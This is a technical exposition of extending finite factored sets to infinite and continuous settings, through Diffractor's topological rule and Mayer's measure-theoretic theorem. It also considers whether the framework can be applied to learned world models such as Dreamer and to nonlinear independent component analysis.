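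Of Garrabrant's candidate definitions, this approach is closest to the one that defines the history as the intersection of all sufficient sets. That intersection is now sufficient, so two allowed variables have disjoint histories exactly when disjoint sets of factors fix them. His disjoint-sets definition therefore gives the same answers. The wheel in the counterexample to the contraction rule is not compact. Adding a limiting position would make it compact, but the result of the chosen coin would not be continuous at that position.

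### How much of the theory carries over

Diffractor reports that all the compositional semigraphoid axioms hold for allowed variables. One of Garrabrant's lemmas needed a new proof because his used partitions that the rule excludes. The lemma is that the history of X and Y together consists of h(X) and the histories of Y given each value of X. In the two-bit example with factors X and V, h(X) is {X} and the history of the second bit given the first is {V}, so the history of both bits together is {X, V}.

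The proof of contraction uses the lemma. Suppose X is orthogonal to Y, and orthogonal to W given Y. Because X is orthogonal to Y, conditioning on Y leaves the history of X unchanged. That history is therefore disjoint from h(Y) and from the history of W given any value of Y. By the lemma, h(Y) and these histories of W make up the history of Y and W together, so X is orthogonal to the pair.

Orthogonality still implies independence, because conditioning on a rectangle keeps the two groups of factors independent. Diffractor proves this for any sets of values of X and Y, but for only one value of Z at a time. When Z has a continuum of values, each may have probability zero, and the equation that defines independence then becomes 0 = 0. Diffractor wanted a stronger result about conditional probabilities but did not prove one. Such a result cannot hold in general, because Mayer later found a Z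 whose parts are all rectangles but where conditioning on Z makes two independent factors dependent.

Diffractor could not prove the converse, that independence implies orthogonality. On a countable set, power series replace Garrabrant's polynomials, with countably many terms and finitely many unknowns in each term. Infinite coin sequences would need uncountably many terms, each a product of infinitely many unknowns. With fair coins, every product is zero, so the terms cannot add up to the total probability of 1.

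Diffractor therefore tried working with events directly. Factoring a polynomial corresponds to dividing the coordinates into the smallest blocks that an event does not connect to one another. If the event is that the first two of three coins match and the third is heads, the blocks are {1, 2} and {3}. Orthogonality is equivalent to a condition on such blocks, but Diffractor could not derive that condition from the independences and left the converse open, calling it "fairly plausible".

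Two short arguments suggest that the answer depends on whether we condition. Both are derived from the definitions and are not published results.

Without conditioning, the converse is true. Suppose the histories of X and Y share a factor b. Then changing b changes X in some setting of the other factors, and changes Y in some setting, perhaps a different one. The two settings may differ in infinitely many factors. But Y is continuous, so we can give all but finitely many factors their values from the first setting, and changing b will still change Y. We then fix those factors and, for each of the others, keep only the values that appear in the two changes. This leaves a finite factored set in which b is still in both histories, so by the finite theorem some distribution makes X and Y dependent.

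With conditioning, two variables can be independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent and still not be orthogonal. Let Z be the entire sequence of coins, except that all heads and all tails get the same value. Joining two points leaves a Hausdorff quotient, so Z is allowed. Given the shared value, the first two coins match, and the history of each contains every coin, so they are not orthogonal given Z. But in every distribution that makes the coins independent, at least one of the two joined sequences has probability zero. Z then determines every coin with probability 1, so the first two coins are independent given Z.

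Mayer deals with such cases by fixing a reference distribution and ignoring events that it gives probability zero. His version of the theorem holds in both directions for any number of factors.

### What the rule costs

The rule excludes many ordinary yes-or-no questions. If an allowed variable has finitely many values, the complement of each part is a union of finitely many closed parts, so it is closed. Each part is therefore open as well as closed. In a connected space, the only such subsets are the empty set and the whole space. Intervals and products of any number of intervals are connected, so every allowed variable with finitely many values is constant on them.

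For example, "x is above 1/2" is not an allowed variable on [0, 1]. The numbers 1/2 + 1/n are above 1/2, but they converge to 1/2, which is not. Moving 1/2 to the other part doesn't help, because numbers just below 1/2 also converge to it. Whether a point in the plane is left of a vertical line is not an allowed variable either, for the same reason. Garrabrant and Filan had used variables of this kind to illustrate orthogonality.

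Allowing countably many values does not help, because any variable on a connected space that is not constant has uncountably many values. The quotient of a connected space is connected, so if two values are a distance d apart, every distance between 0 and d also occurs. One can replace a sharp threshold with a ramp, such as one that is 0 up to 0.49, rises steadily, and is 1 from 0.51 onwards. The ramp is allowed and has the same history as the threshold, but it is a different variable.

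Coin sequences do have allowed variables with finitely many values, but each depends on only finitely many coins. Each part of such a variable is open, so it is a union of events that each restrict finitely many coins. The part is also compact, so finitely many of those events cover it. These variables already had histories without topology, so the rule helps only with variables that have infinitely many values, such as the position of the first tail.

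Requiring compactness excludes the real line, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence. This rules out any factor that can take every real value, such as one with a bell-curve distribution. Adding the endpoints −∞ and +∞ makes the line compact, but then the sum of two factors is not an allowed variable. If one factor grows to +∞ while the other falls to −∞, their sum can approach any number, so no value at the point (+∞, −∞) makes the sum continuous.

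### Factorisations of a topological space

On a finite set, any arrangement of the elements in a grid gives a factorisation. Diffractor's rule is much stricter because it requires each factor to be an allowed variable, which makes the map from an outcome to its list of factor values continuous. This map is a bijection from a compact space to a Hausdorff space, so its inverse is also continuous. An allowed factorisation must therefore match a product structure that the topology of S already has.

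The interval [0, 1] has no such structure. Suppose it were a product of two factors with at least two values each. Both factors would be connected, because they would be continuous images of the interval. The product would then be a grid, possibly with infinitely many rows and columns, in which every row and column is connected. If one point is removed, the rows and columns that avoid it still cover the rest of the grid, and each of those rows crosses each of those columns, so the rest is connected. But removing 1/2 from [0, 1] disconnects it, so the interval cannot be such a product.

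Like a finite set of prime size, the interval therefore allows only the trivial factorisation, which cannot put any variables in order. Without its topology, the interval has many other factorisations, because it has as many points as a square, but their factors are not continuous.

When a space has a product structure, its topology does not determine which factorisation to choose. The unit square has the factors x and y, but x and y^(1+x) also work, because for each x, y^(1+x) stretches the interval [0, 1] continuously onto itself. Neither x nor y comes before the other in the first factorisation, but x is strictly before y in the second. An analyst would still need data to choose between them, as with {X, Y} and {X, V}.

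A model can also have more elements than there are outcomes. *Countably Factored Spaces* mentions but does not use a theorem that every compact metrizable space is a quotient of the space of infinite bit strings. For [0, 1], we can read the bits as binary digits. The strings 0111… and 1000… both represent 1/2, so the quotient joins them. This also shows the problem with the threshold at one half. The first bit is an allowed variable on the strings, but it has different values on the two strings for 1/2.

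### Countable sets and continuous time

Filan independently extended the theory to countable sets. These have only finitely many factors, so the extension needs no topology. According to Diffractor, it covers all of Garrabrant's results, not only the fundamental theorem. The difficult direction of the theorem was again from independence to orthogonality, and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (forum name TurnTrout) helped with it.

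| Outcomes | Factors | Filan's extension | Diffractor's extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of whole numbers | 2 | Covered | Not compact |
| Infinite coin sequences | Infinitely many | Uncountable | Covered |
| Points of the unit square | 2 | Uncountable | Covered |
| Points of the whole plane | 2 | Uncountable | Not compact |

Filan does not appear to have published the proof. The Alignment Forum's page of posts about finite factored sets lists two of his worked examples of conditional orthogonality, but no post on countable sets. The claim therefore rests on Diffractor's report, although the argument that reduces a model with finitely many factors to a finite model leads to the same theorem.

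The earlier model of continuous time, with one two-valued factor for every fraction between 0 and 1, fits Diffractor's rule. The rule allows the variable X(t), which records all the factors up to time t, because it is continuous. The rule excludes the variable that had no history in that model, which records whether all the factors agree just before t, because we can always change its value by changing factors arbitrarily far down the list. Since histories of infinitely many variables combine, there is also a variable for everything strictly before t. If t is a fraction, this variable's history is that of X(t) without the factor at t.

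X(t) exists for every real t between 0 and 1, but only countably many of these moments can have factors of their own. A separate independent factor for each real moment would make uncountably many factors, and no compact metrizable space has that many.

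## Can measure theory extend the theory to continuous variables?

If we first decide which events to ignore, measure theory gives every variable a history and restores both directions of the fundamental theorem for any number of factors. Matthias Mayer worked this out in a series of forum posts and a paper. His version allows factors that can take any real value, as well as thresholds such as "x is above 1/2", which the topological approach excludes. It is much less useful for inferring time, because a continuous space has far too many factorisations.

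A measurable space is a set together with a collection of events that can have probabilities. A variable is measurable if, for each range of values, the outcomes that put the variable in that range form one of those events. On the real line, the usual events are the Borel sets, which are built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Almost any set or function one can write down is measurable. A null event is one with probability zero, and a statement holds almost surely if its exceptions form a null event.

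Mayer's bachelor's thesis dealt with the case without conditioning, where little changes if there are finitely many factors. The later work deals with conditioning on a continuous variable. Mayer wrote that a direct application needs a variable with uncountably many values and gave the example of real-valued data points that lie almost exactly on a diagonal line.

### Conditioning on a value with probability zero

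The finite theory conditions on one value z of Z at a time, which does not work if every z has probability zero. For well-behaved variables, we can instead condition on Z being within a small distance of z and let the distance shrink. The result depends on outcomes near the event Z = z as well as those in it.

The rectangle condition looks only at the event itself, and Mayer found a case where that is not enough. There are two factors, each a number in [0, 1] or in [2, 3], so the outcomes fill four unit squares. Z takes values (a, b) in the unit square, and each value leaves four possible outcomes:

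- The first factor is either a or 2 + ab + (1 − b)a².
- The second factor is either b or 2 + ab + (1 − a)b².

All four combinations are possible, so the outcomes are the corners of a rectangle. By the rectangle condition, the two factors should stay independent given Z.

They do not. Suppose both factors are uniformly distributed, and take a = b = 1/2, so that each factor is either 0.5 or 2.375. A small disc of values around (1/2, 1/2) corresponds to a small patch in each of the four squares. As the disc shrinks, the areas of the patches approach the ratio 16 : 16 : 16 : 15, with the smallest patch at the corner where both factors are above 2. That corner therefore has probability 15/63, and the other three have 16/63 each. Independence would require the products of the probabilities at diagonally opposite corners to be equal, but they are proportional to 16 × 15 and 16 × 16.

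Mayer therefore replaces the rectangle condition with the independence it was meant to guarantee. A set of factors can be a history given Z only if those factors are independent of all the others given Z. The independence must hold in every distribution under consideration, but checking one is enough, because changing the distributions of the factors multiplies probabilities by a separate weight for each factor. These weights split into a product for the factors in the set and a product for the rest, so the independence still holds.

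### Histories that depend on the outcome

Suppose the factors are a coin C and two numbers, U₁ and U₂. If the coin lands heads, the variable X copies U₁ and the variable Y copies U₂. If it lands tails, X copies U₂ and Y copies U₁.

| What we know | History of X | History of Y |
|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | {U₁} | {U₂} |
| The coin landed tails | {U₂} | {U₁} |
| Nothing | {C, U₁, U₂} | {C, U₁, U₂} |

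Whichever way the coin lands, the histories of X and Y given that outcome are disjoint, so X and Y are orthogonal given C. Without conditioning on C, their histories overlap. The statistics agree with this. Suppose that the coin is fair, and that U₁ is below 1/2 with probability 0.8 and U₂ with probability 0.2. Then X and Y are each below 1/2 with probability 0.5, but the probability that both are is 0.16, whereas independence would require 0.25. If U₁ and U₂ had the same distribution, X and Y would be independent, but only by coincidence.

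If we used a single set of factors for the history of X given the coin, it would have to be {U₁, U₂} to cover both cases. The same is true of Y, so the two histories would overlap and we couldn't tell from them that X and Y are orthogonal given the coin. The finite theory avoids this by computing a separate history for each value of the coin. But suppose we replace the coin with a dial that shows a number between 0 and 1, with the switch at 1/2. Each reading then has probability zero, so Mayer defines the whole history at once, as a function that assigns a set of factors to each outcome. He calls this function a random index set.

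This function may depend only on Z, because otherwise the choice of factors could itself reveal information. For example, suppose a rule looks at two bits and shows the first if they match and the second if they don't. Anyone who sees which bit the rule chose and its value can work out both bits, even though the rule selects only one factor.

### Fixing the null events

A smallest history may not exist even when histories can vary. Mayer shows this with the same four-corner variable Z. Let X be the first factor, pick one value z₀ of Z, and consider the rule "use both factors, except when Z = z₀, where the first factor alone is enough". This rule meets the requirements in every distribution that makes the factors independent, because the exception makes no difference if z₀ has probability zero. If z₀ has positive probability, the four corners form an ordinary finite rectangle, and independence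 still holds.

Such a rule exists for every value z₀. A smallest rule would have to be contained in all of them, so it would use only the first factor everywhere. That rule fails because the two factors are dependent given Z under the uniform distribution. As with "finitely many heads", we can omit the second factor at any one value, but not at all values together.

Choosing a reference distribution ℙ in advance and ignoring whatever has probability zero under it removes the conflict. If ℙ is uniform, each exceptional value z₀ has probability zero, so all these rules count as the same rule, which uses both factors.

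Mayer compares random index sets one factor at a time. One set is contained in another if, for each factor, the event that only the first set includes it is null. With uncountably many factors, a set that always has a member can count as empty. Suppose there is one factor for each number from 0 to 1, and each factor's value is uniformly distributed over that range. The random set containing only the factor whose label equals the value of factor 0 always has exactly one member. But it includes any particular factor with probability zero, so under this definition it is contained in the empty set.

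Mayer proves that a smallest history always exists when the null events are fixed. The proof follows the same steps as the topological one, but uses the reasoning behind the zero–one law instead of continuity to take the limit of a shrinking chain of sufficient sets. Anything that every set in the chain determines is independent of itself given Z and the factors common to all the sets, so Z and those factors determine it almost surely.

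With fair coins as the reference measure, "finitely many heads", "all heads" and "all tails" are almost surely false, so they count as constants. Their histories are therefore empty, and the theory does not have to exclude them.

### The theorem

Mayer's theorem has these assumptions:

- ℙ is a probability distribution on a measurable space, complete in the sense that every subset of a null event also counts as an event.
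- (Uᵢ), with i in an index set I, is a family of measurable variables that are independent under ℙ. These are the factors, and I may be finite, countable or uncountable.
- X, Y and Z are measurable variables that the factors determine.

By the theorem, the histories of X and Y given Z, written H(X | Z) and H(Y | Z), are almost surely disjoint if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution P that makes the factors independent and has the same null events as ℙ.

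The abstract describes a slightly wider class, the distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to ℙ. These give probability zero to every event that is null under ℙ, but may also give probability zero to other events. The same conditional independences hold throughout both classes, because distributions with exactly the null events of ℙ can approximate the others as closely as we like, and conditional independence still holds in the limit.

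The November 2023 forum post proved the theorem only for finitely many factors. The December 2024 paper removes that restriction and connects the theory to structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes and an independent noise source.

One direction of the proof is short. If the histories are disjoint, then X and Y each depend, given Z, on a separate group of factors, and the two groups are independent given Z.

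For the other direction, suppose X and Y are independent given Z in every permitted distribution. Let P and Q be two permitted distributions that differ only in the distribution of one factor, i. Their average is also permitted, because averaging two distributions of a single factor cannot make the factors dependent. So X and Y are independent given Z under P, Q and their average.

Mixing two populations usually creates a dependence, though. If A and B both have probability 0.8 in one population and 0.2 in the other, and are independent in each, then in an equal mixture each has probability 0.5, but both occur with probability 0.34 instead of 0.25. In general, for an event A about X and an event B about Y, the mixture departs from independence by

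w(1 − w) · (P(A | Z) − Q(A | Z)) · (P(B | Z) − Q(B | Z)),

where w is the weight of P in the mixture once we know Z, and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Since the departure must be zero, one of the two differences is zero for almost every outcome. Changing the distribution of factor i therefore leaves either the probability of A or the probability of B as it was.

However, one pair of distributions might change only A's probability and another pair only B's. Mayer rules this out by proving that if any pair changes A's probability throughout some region of outcomes, then such pairs exist arbitrarily close to every other pair. We can therefore take a pair that changes B's probability and adjust it slightly so that it changes A's too. If the adjustment is small enough, B's probability still changes on part of the region, which contradicts the formula. So for almost every outcome, factor i is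 irrelevant either to X or to Y. The last step is proving that the factors relevant to a variable in this sense are exactly those in its history.

Mayer also gives a reason for preferring this definition of history. He lists four properties that a history should have:

- It depends only on Z.
- Disjoint histories correspond exactly to independence in all the permitted distributions.
- A variable that carries more information never has a smaller history.
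- Each factor's label stays attached to that factor, so that one cannot get another valid history by shuffling the labels.

His history is the largest function with all four properties.

### What the reference distribution excludes

With finitely many factors, fixing the null events is a mild restriction. Each factor can have any distribution that has the same null events as its reference distribution. For example, if the reference is a bell curve, the factor can have a bell curve with any mean and any positive variance. It can't have a distribution that gives positive probability to a single number, because a bell curve gives that number probability zero.

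With infinitely many factors, each factor can have a permitted distribution while the combination is not permitted. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 when this happens, and Mayer uses his criterion for two product distributions to have the same null events. For coins, suppose the nth coin lands heads with probability pₙ in one distribution and qₙ in the other, all strictly between 0 and 1. Let

ρₙ = √(pₙqₙ) + √((1 − pₙ)(1 − qₙ)).

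This number is 1 if the two probabilities are equal and smaller otherwise. If the product of all the ρₙ is positive, the two distributions assign probability 0 to the same events. If the product is zero, they are singular, meaning some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other.

For fair coins and coins that all land heads with probability 0.6, every ρₙ is about 0.9949. The product is about 0.006 after a thousand coins and tends to zero, so the two distributions are singular. This also follows from the law of large numbers, since the event that the long-run share of heads is 0.6 has probability 1 for the biased coins and 0 for the fair ones.

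If the reference is a sequence of fair coins, the theorem allows the first thousand coins, or the first billion, to land heads with probability 0.6, but not all of them. Infinitely many coins can be biased only if the biases shrink fast enough. If the nth coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + εₙ, then ρₙ is approximately 1 − εₙ²/2 for small εₙ, so the sum of the εₙ² must be finite. This holds for εₙ = 1/(4n) but not for εₙ = 1/(4√n). An analyst who knows that all the coins have the same probability of heads, but not what it is, cannot cover the possibilities with a single reference.

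The choice of reference can also change a history. With fair coins, "all heads" has probability 0, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to the first coin. With the earlier biases that gave "all heads" probability 1/2, its history contains every coin, and it depends on the first coin because it cannot happen if that coin lands tails. The coins are independent under both references, but the first coin is strictly before "all heads" only under the biased one. Variables that depend on only finitely many coins have the same history under both.

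### Does this settle Garrabrant's conjecture?

Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds for any finite number of factors. Whether it does depends on how "independent given Z" is defined for a continuous Z.

If it means the equation in the finite theorem, it is trivially true whenever P(z) is zero. The conjecture holds on this reading, by the argument that reduces a space with finitely many factors to a finite space.

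If conditional independence means independence of the conditional distributions, as it usually does for continuous variables, the conjecture fails for Garrabrant's definition of history. In the four-corner counterexample, the two factors are orthogonal given Z by the rectangle condition but dependent in the uniform distribution. With Mayer's definition, the theorem holds even for infinitely many factors.

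### Factorisations of a measurable space

The theorem assumes the factors are given. To find them from data, we would need to know which factorisations a continuous space has, and requiring them to be measurable rules out very few.

The interval [0, 1] has only the trivial factorisation if factors must be continuous. Without that requirement, we can split a number's decimal digits into those in odd and even positions, so that 0.12345678… becomes the pair 0.1357… and 0.2468…. Each pair comes from one original number, apart from the ambiguity between expressions such as 0.4999… and 0.5000…. By a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski, there is also an exact one-to-one matching between the interval and the unit square that is measurable in both directions, which makes the two spaces Borel-isomorphic.

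Splitting the digits of a number in the interval into three groups gives three factors, and splitting them into infinitely many groups gives infinitely many factors. The interval is Borel-isomorphic to every finite power of itself and to its countably infinite power. Continuous spaces therefore have no equivalent of the obstacle for finite sets of prime size, which can't be split into smaller factors.

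A probability distribution doesn't narrow the choice much either. If a number is uniform on [0, 1], its digits are independent, so all these factorisations have independent factors. The same problem arises with less artificial variables, such as height and weight. Suppose the two have a continuous joint distribution, and let R be a person's weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. R is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height, and together R and height determine weight. If we take height and R as the factors, height is strictly before weight, provided the two are dependent. If we instead take weight and the person's height percentile among people of the same weight, weight is strictly before height. Both factorisations fit the distribution perfectly. In the earlier example with four outcomes, by contrast, the probabilities allowed only one of the three factorisations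 into two bits.

This affects the kind of inference that Mayer describes as the paper's application. He restates Garrabrant's two-bit example for structural causal models, using variables V₁ and V₂ and a third variable Z, which represents whether the two bits are equal. If the independence of V₁ and Z is structural and not a coincidence, then V₁ is an ancestor of V₂ in every such model.

In a continuous example, let V₂ be V₁ plus independent noise, and let Z be the difference V₂ − V₁. Z is independent of V₁, and this independence indicates the direction from V₁ to V₂. But if V₁ and the noise both follow the same bell curve, then V₁ − V₂/2 is independent of V₂, which indicates the opposite direction. The two independences cannot both be structural. Other distributions may avoid this coincidence, but the percentile of V₁ among cases with the same V₂ is always independent of V₂.

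Such conflicts are unavoidable for any continuous distribution if the orthogonality database is built from all the measurable variables. This follows from the definitions but is not a published result. We can cut any continuous distribution into four events with probability 1/4 each, for example by cutting a bell curve at its quartiles. Treated as four outcomes, these events have the uniform distribution, which produces an inconsistent database.

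On a finite set, only special distributions cause this problem. Mayer's theorem does not remove the problem for continuous distributions, because it concerns independences that hold across a whole class of distributions, while data come from a single distribution. A coincidental independence may still be unlikely for any three variables chosen in advance, but the problem arises from considering all variables at once, as Garrabrant wanted to do. An analyst with continuous data has to restrict the variables, for example to smooth functions or a fixed list of thresholds, and the inferred order can depend on that restriction.

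### Continuous time and causal spaces

The theorem allows uncountably many factors, but it does not provide a natural set of factors for continuous time. Mayer considers it unclear how to extend the theory to continuous-time Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the present.

Brownian motion, the random path of a particle, shows the difficulty. Its movements over separate stretches of time are independent, so we can use each one as a factor. But every stretch can be divided again, which leaves no finest set of factors. A standard construction does build the path between times 0 and 1 from countably many independent bell-curve variables. The first variable sets the position at time 1, the first and second together set the position at time 1/2, and the rest fill in further midpoints. If these variables are the factors, the history of the position at time 1 contains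 only the first, while the history of the position at time 1/2 contains the first two. The theory therefore places the position at time 1 strictly before the position at time 1/2, even though it occurs later.

Causal spaces, which Junhyung Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this difficulty by letting components depend on one another. A causal space is also a product of measurable spaces, and it can have one component for every moment in time. For each set of components, the analyst specifies the distribution that results from intervening to set their values. Intervening on nothing must leave the original distribution unchanged, and a component that we set must keep the value we gave it.

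Suppose a particle follows Brownian motion starting at 0. Moving it to 0 at time 1 changes its path only from then on, so the variance of its position at time 1/2 is still 1/2. If we instead observe that the particle is at 0 at time 1, we also learn about its earlier path, and that variance falls to 1/4. A causal space can represent both cases, but it does not derive the direction of time from independence, because the analyst supplies that direction when specifying the effects of interventions.

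## Do these limits prevent use on learned world models?

The limits rule out running Garrabrant's full inference on a typical current world model, a learned system that predicts how its environment changes, because the model's state has far too many possible values. They still allow a more modest use, which is to take a factorisation from the model's design or training and then test it. Some world models store part of their state as a list of separate variables, much like an element of a factored set.

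### The size of a Dreamer state

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents the third version, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. At each time step, an encoder turns the current image into a code z, a list of variables that each take one of finitely many values. Another network keeps a memory h, a list of real numbers that it updates from the previous code and action. The state consists of z and h.

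*Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) uses a small version of this model, whose code has 32 variables with 32 values each, giving 32³² = 2¹⁶⁰ possible codes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) keeps the number of variables the same at every model size but gives each one 64 values in the default 200-million-parameter model. *DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robotic manipulation, doubles the number of variables instead.

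| Model | Variables in the code | Values per variable | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small third Dreamer | 32 | 32 | 2¹⁶⁰, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
| Default third Dreamer | 32 | 64 | 2¹⁹², about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| DreamFormer | 64 | 32 | 2³²⁰, about 2.1 × 10⁹⁶ |

Nobody could store a table with one row per code. Even at one atom per row, the table for the smallest model would use about one per cent of the atoms in the Earth. A search over factorisations is even less feasible. The counting formula gives the number of ways to write 2¹⁶⁰ codes as a product of 32 factors with 32 parts each. That number has about 7 × 10⁴⁹ digits, which is about half the number of atoms in the Earth.

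Training data could not fill such a table either. On Atari games, the default model makes about 1.5 million training updates on 1,024 time steps each, so training covers at most about 1.5 billion of its 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ codes. The other codes can still occur, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the probabilities for every variable.

The code is also only part of the state, which includes h. In the default model, h consists of 8,192 real numbers, and even in the smaller version that *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tests, it has 512.

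### The case that the limits block application

Garrabrant's inference starts from the whole set of outcomes and every variable on it. The pair test is fast when a table lists the outcomes, but for the smallest model it would have to go through about 10⁹⁶ pairs of codes. A network describes its variables far more compactly than a table, but checking even one orthogonality from compact descriptions is coNP-complete in the worst case. No known algorithm for the full inference scales to sets of this size.

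The factored space models of 2024 do not cover the whole state anyway, because they are finite and h consists of real numbers.

Finding a model that fits would also prove little by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution on a finite set has a trivial factored space model with a single factor, and may have many others. An analyst who finds a model with several factors still has to show that those factors are informative about the environment.

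### The case that they do not

An analyst with a good candidate factorisation doesn't need to search all of them, and the model's architecture supplies one. The 32 variables of a Dreamer code are a factorisation of the set of codes, since each combination of values picks out exactly one code. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that also gives each object in the scene its own code, with 16 variables of 16 values. These codes suggest coarser factors, one for each object.

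Training also avoids enumerating candidates, by repeatedly adjusting all the parameters in whatever direction reduces the prediction error. Discrete codes complicate this, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the code unchanged and so doesn't show which direction would reduce the error. Hafner and colleagues use a standard workaround called straight-through gradients, which treat the sampling step as if it passed small changes through.

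Testing one proposed factorisation is cheap by comparison. The 32 variables form 496 pairs, and a table for one pair has 1,024 cells in the smallest model, so a few million sampled codes are enough to reveal any strong dependence between two variables. Pairs alone cannot show that all 32 variables are independent together, as the uniform distribution on four outcomes illustrates. A more demanding test makes artificial codes by taking each variable's value from a different sample, then trains a classifier to tell them from real codes. If the variables are independent, no classifier can do better than chance. (A classifier that fails does not prove independence, since a better one might succeed.)

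The Dreamer variables would probably fail this test. The model uses h to predict each variable separately, so its predictions make the variables independent given h, but not overall. For example, two variables that both reflect whether it is night in the game will vary together.

An analyst can also ask a narrower question than Garrabrant did in 2021. Garrabrant and colleagues call a model a perfect map, relative to a chosen family of variables, if its structural independences match the statistical independences exactly. The family can be small and can include functions of the raw data. Their example is the positions of objects in an image, which are functions of the pixels. But someone must again choose the variables.

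Inferring time from statistics is only one use of the framework, and Garrabrant has written that he is excited about other directions. If the factors are already known, an analyst can study histories, orthogonality and time without first inferring a model.

### Random draws as factors

Dreamer has a set of independent factors that nobody needs to infer. The argument for this comes from the definitions, not from a published result.

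When the agent trains, the world model simulates the next 16 steps from a stored state. At each step it updates h, computes a probability for each value of each of the 32 variables in the code, and draws the values at random. A program can make each draw with one independent random number. Given the starting state, the whole run is a function of these 16 × 32 = 512 random numbers and the ones that select the actions. The possible runs therefore form a factored set with the random numbers as factors, just as the starting cells are the factors in the Game of Life.

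The history of the predicted reward at step 10, for instance, is the set of random numbers that can affect it. Two variables in the code at step 10 usually share earlier random numbers, so they are not orthogonal. But once we know h at that step, each depends only on its own random number, so they are orthogonal given h.

To estimate a variable's history, we can change one random number, repeat the run and see whether the variable changes. Doing this a thousand times for each of the 512 numbers takes about half a million runs. This is feasible because *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, a poster about the second Dreamer, reports that one graphics processor can predict several thousand runs in a large batch. This method can show that a factor belongs to the history but can't rule one out.

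The harder problem is that the neural network mixes the parts of h together at each update, so nearly every earlier random number will change h slightly. Exact histories would then contain nearly all the earlier factors, and the time order they define would only repeat the order of the steps.

We could use approximate histories that ignore small effects, but then the theorems no longer apply. For example, turning over one of 511 fair coins changes the majority result only if the other 510 split evenly, which has a probability of about 3.5%. If we ignore effects with a probability below 5%, the majority has an empty history, even though the coins determine it completely. A similar problem arose in the infinite theory with the variable "finitely many heads", which no single coin affected but all the coins together determined.

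### Does finite precision make the infinite theory unnecessary?

Computers store every number in finitely many bits, so h also has finitely many possible values. In principle, the finite theorems cover the whole state of any network.

This matters more now that some world models have no discrete code. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which compresses video frames into continuous numbers between −1 and 1. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this design with 64 × 64 = 4,096 such numbers per frame. Half precision, a common 16-bit format, has 30,721 different values from −1 to 1, counting +0 and −0 as one. At that precision, there are 30,721⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible frame representations, a number with more than 18,000 digits.

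The finite theory treats the 30,721 values of one coordinate as unrelated labels. Since 30,721 = 31 × 991, the coordinate can split into two factors. For example, we can cut the range into 31 blocks of 991 neighbouring values, so that one factor is the block a number is in and the other is its place within the block. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has 32,513 = 13 × 41 × 61 values in the same range, so the coordinate can split into three factors there. These factors come from the number format, not the environment. Without rounding, the interval has only the trivial factorisation if the factors must be continuous.

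Rounding can also destroy real structure. In exact arithmetic, any two of x, y and x + y determine the third, and Garrabrant's two-bit proof relies on this property. In half precision, 1 + 0.0001 rounds to 1, so x and the sum no longer determine y.

The finite theorems apply to a computer because it has finitely many states, but some of the factorisations they allow depend on irrelevant details of storage. A useful finding about a world model should still hold if its numbers are stored in 32 bits instead of 16. The infinite theory is relevant because it describes what remains when rounding no longer matters. The existing versions do this imperfectly, since the topological version excludes simple thresholds and the measure-theoretic version allows far too many factorisations.

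### Too many sets of independent factors

Having too many possible factorisations is also a well-known problem in machine learning. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures, such as individual voices from several microphone recordings. If each mixture is a weighted sum of the sources, and at most one source has a normal distribution, independence is enough to identify the sources, apart from their order and scale.

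Nonlinear ICA allows any smooth, invertible function to mix the sources, so independence is not enough to identify them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that such problems always have many solutions. Suppose the true factors are two independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1.

1. Stretch each number so that it follows a standard bell curve.
2. Rotate the plane by any angle. Two independent standard bell curves form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction, so the new coordinates are independent too.
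3. Undo the stretching, so that each new coordinate is again uniform between 0 and 1.

Each angle of rotation gives a new pair of independent factors that fits the data equally well, except for quarter turns, which only swap or reverse the factors. Every step is smooth away from the edges of the square, so requiring smoothness does not rule out these alternatives. Francesco Locatello and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no method can reliably learn the true factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the data or the model.

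### Which assumptions restore uniqueness

Time, interventions and sparsity can each supply the missing information. To see how, let x₁ and x₂ be independent bell-curve variables with variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

At any single moment, the pair (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (x₁, x₂).

Correlations over time can distinguish the original pair from the rotated pair. Suppose x₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, while the correlation for x₂ is 0.1. The present value of x₁ is independent of the next value of x₂, but the present value of u₁ and the next value of u₂ have a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, which shows that u₁ and u₂ are mixtures. If x₁ and x₂ changed equally slowly, this correlation would be zero and the test would not distinguish the pairs. In 2016 and 2017, Hyvärinen and Hiroshi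 Morioka proved that nonlinear ICA can recover sources whose distributions change over time in sufficiently different ways, or whose successive values depend on each other in suitable ways.

Suppose an action intervenes on x₁, raising its variance to 4 and leaving x₂ unchanged. The true factors remain independent, but u₁ and u₂ now have a correlation of 0.6. In 2023, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved more generally that, under some technical conditions, two different interventions on each hidden variable are enough to identify the variables, even when the analyst does not know which variable each intervention targets.

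Interventions also help because the fundamental theorem covers a class of distributions, while ordinary data come from only one. Each intervention that changes a factor's distribution provides another distribution from that class, and a coincidental independence is unlikely to hold under several interventions.

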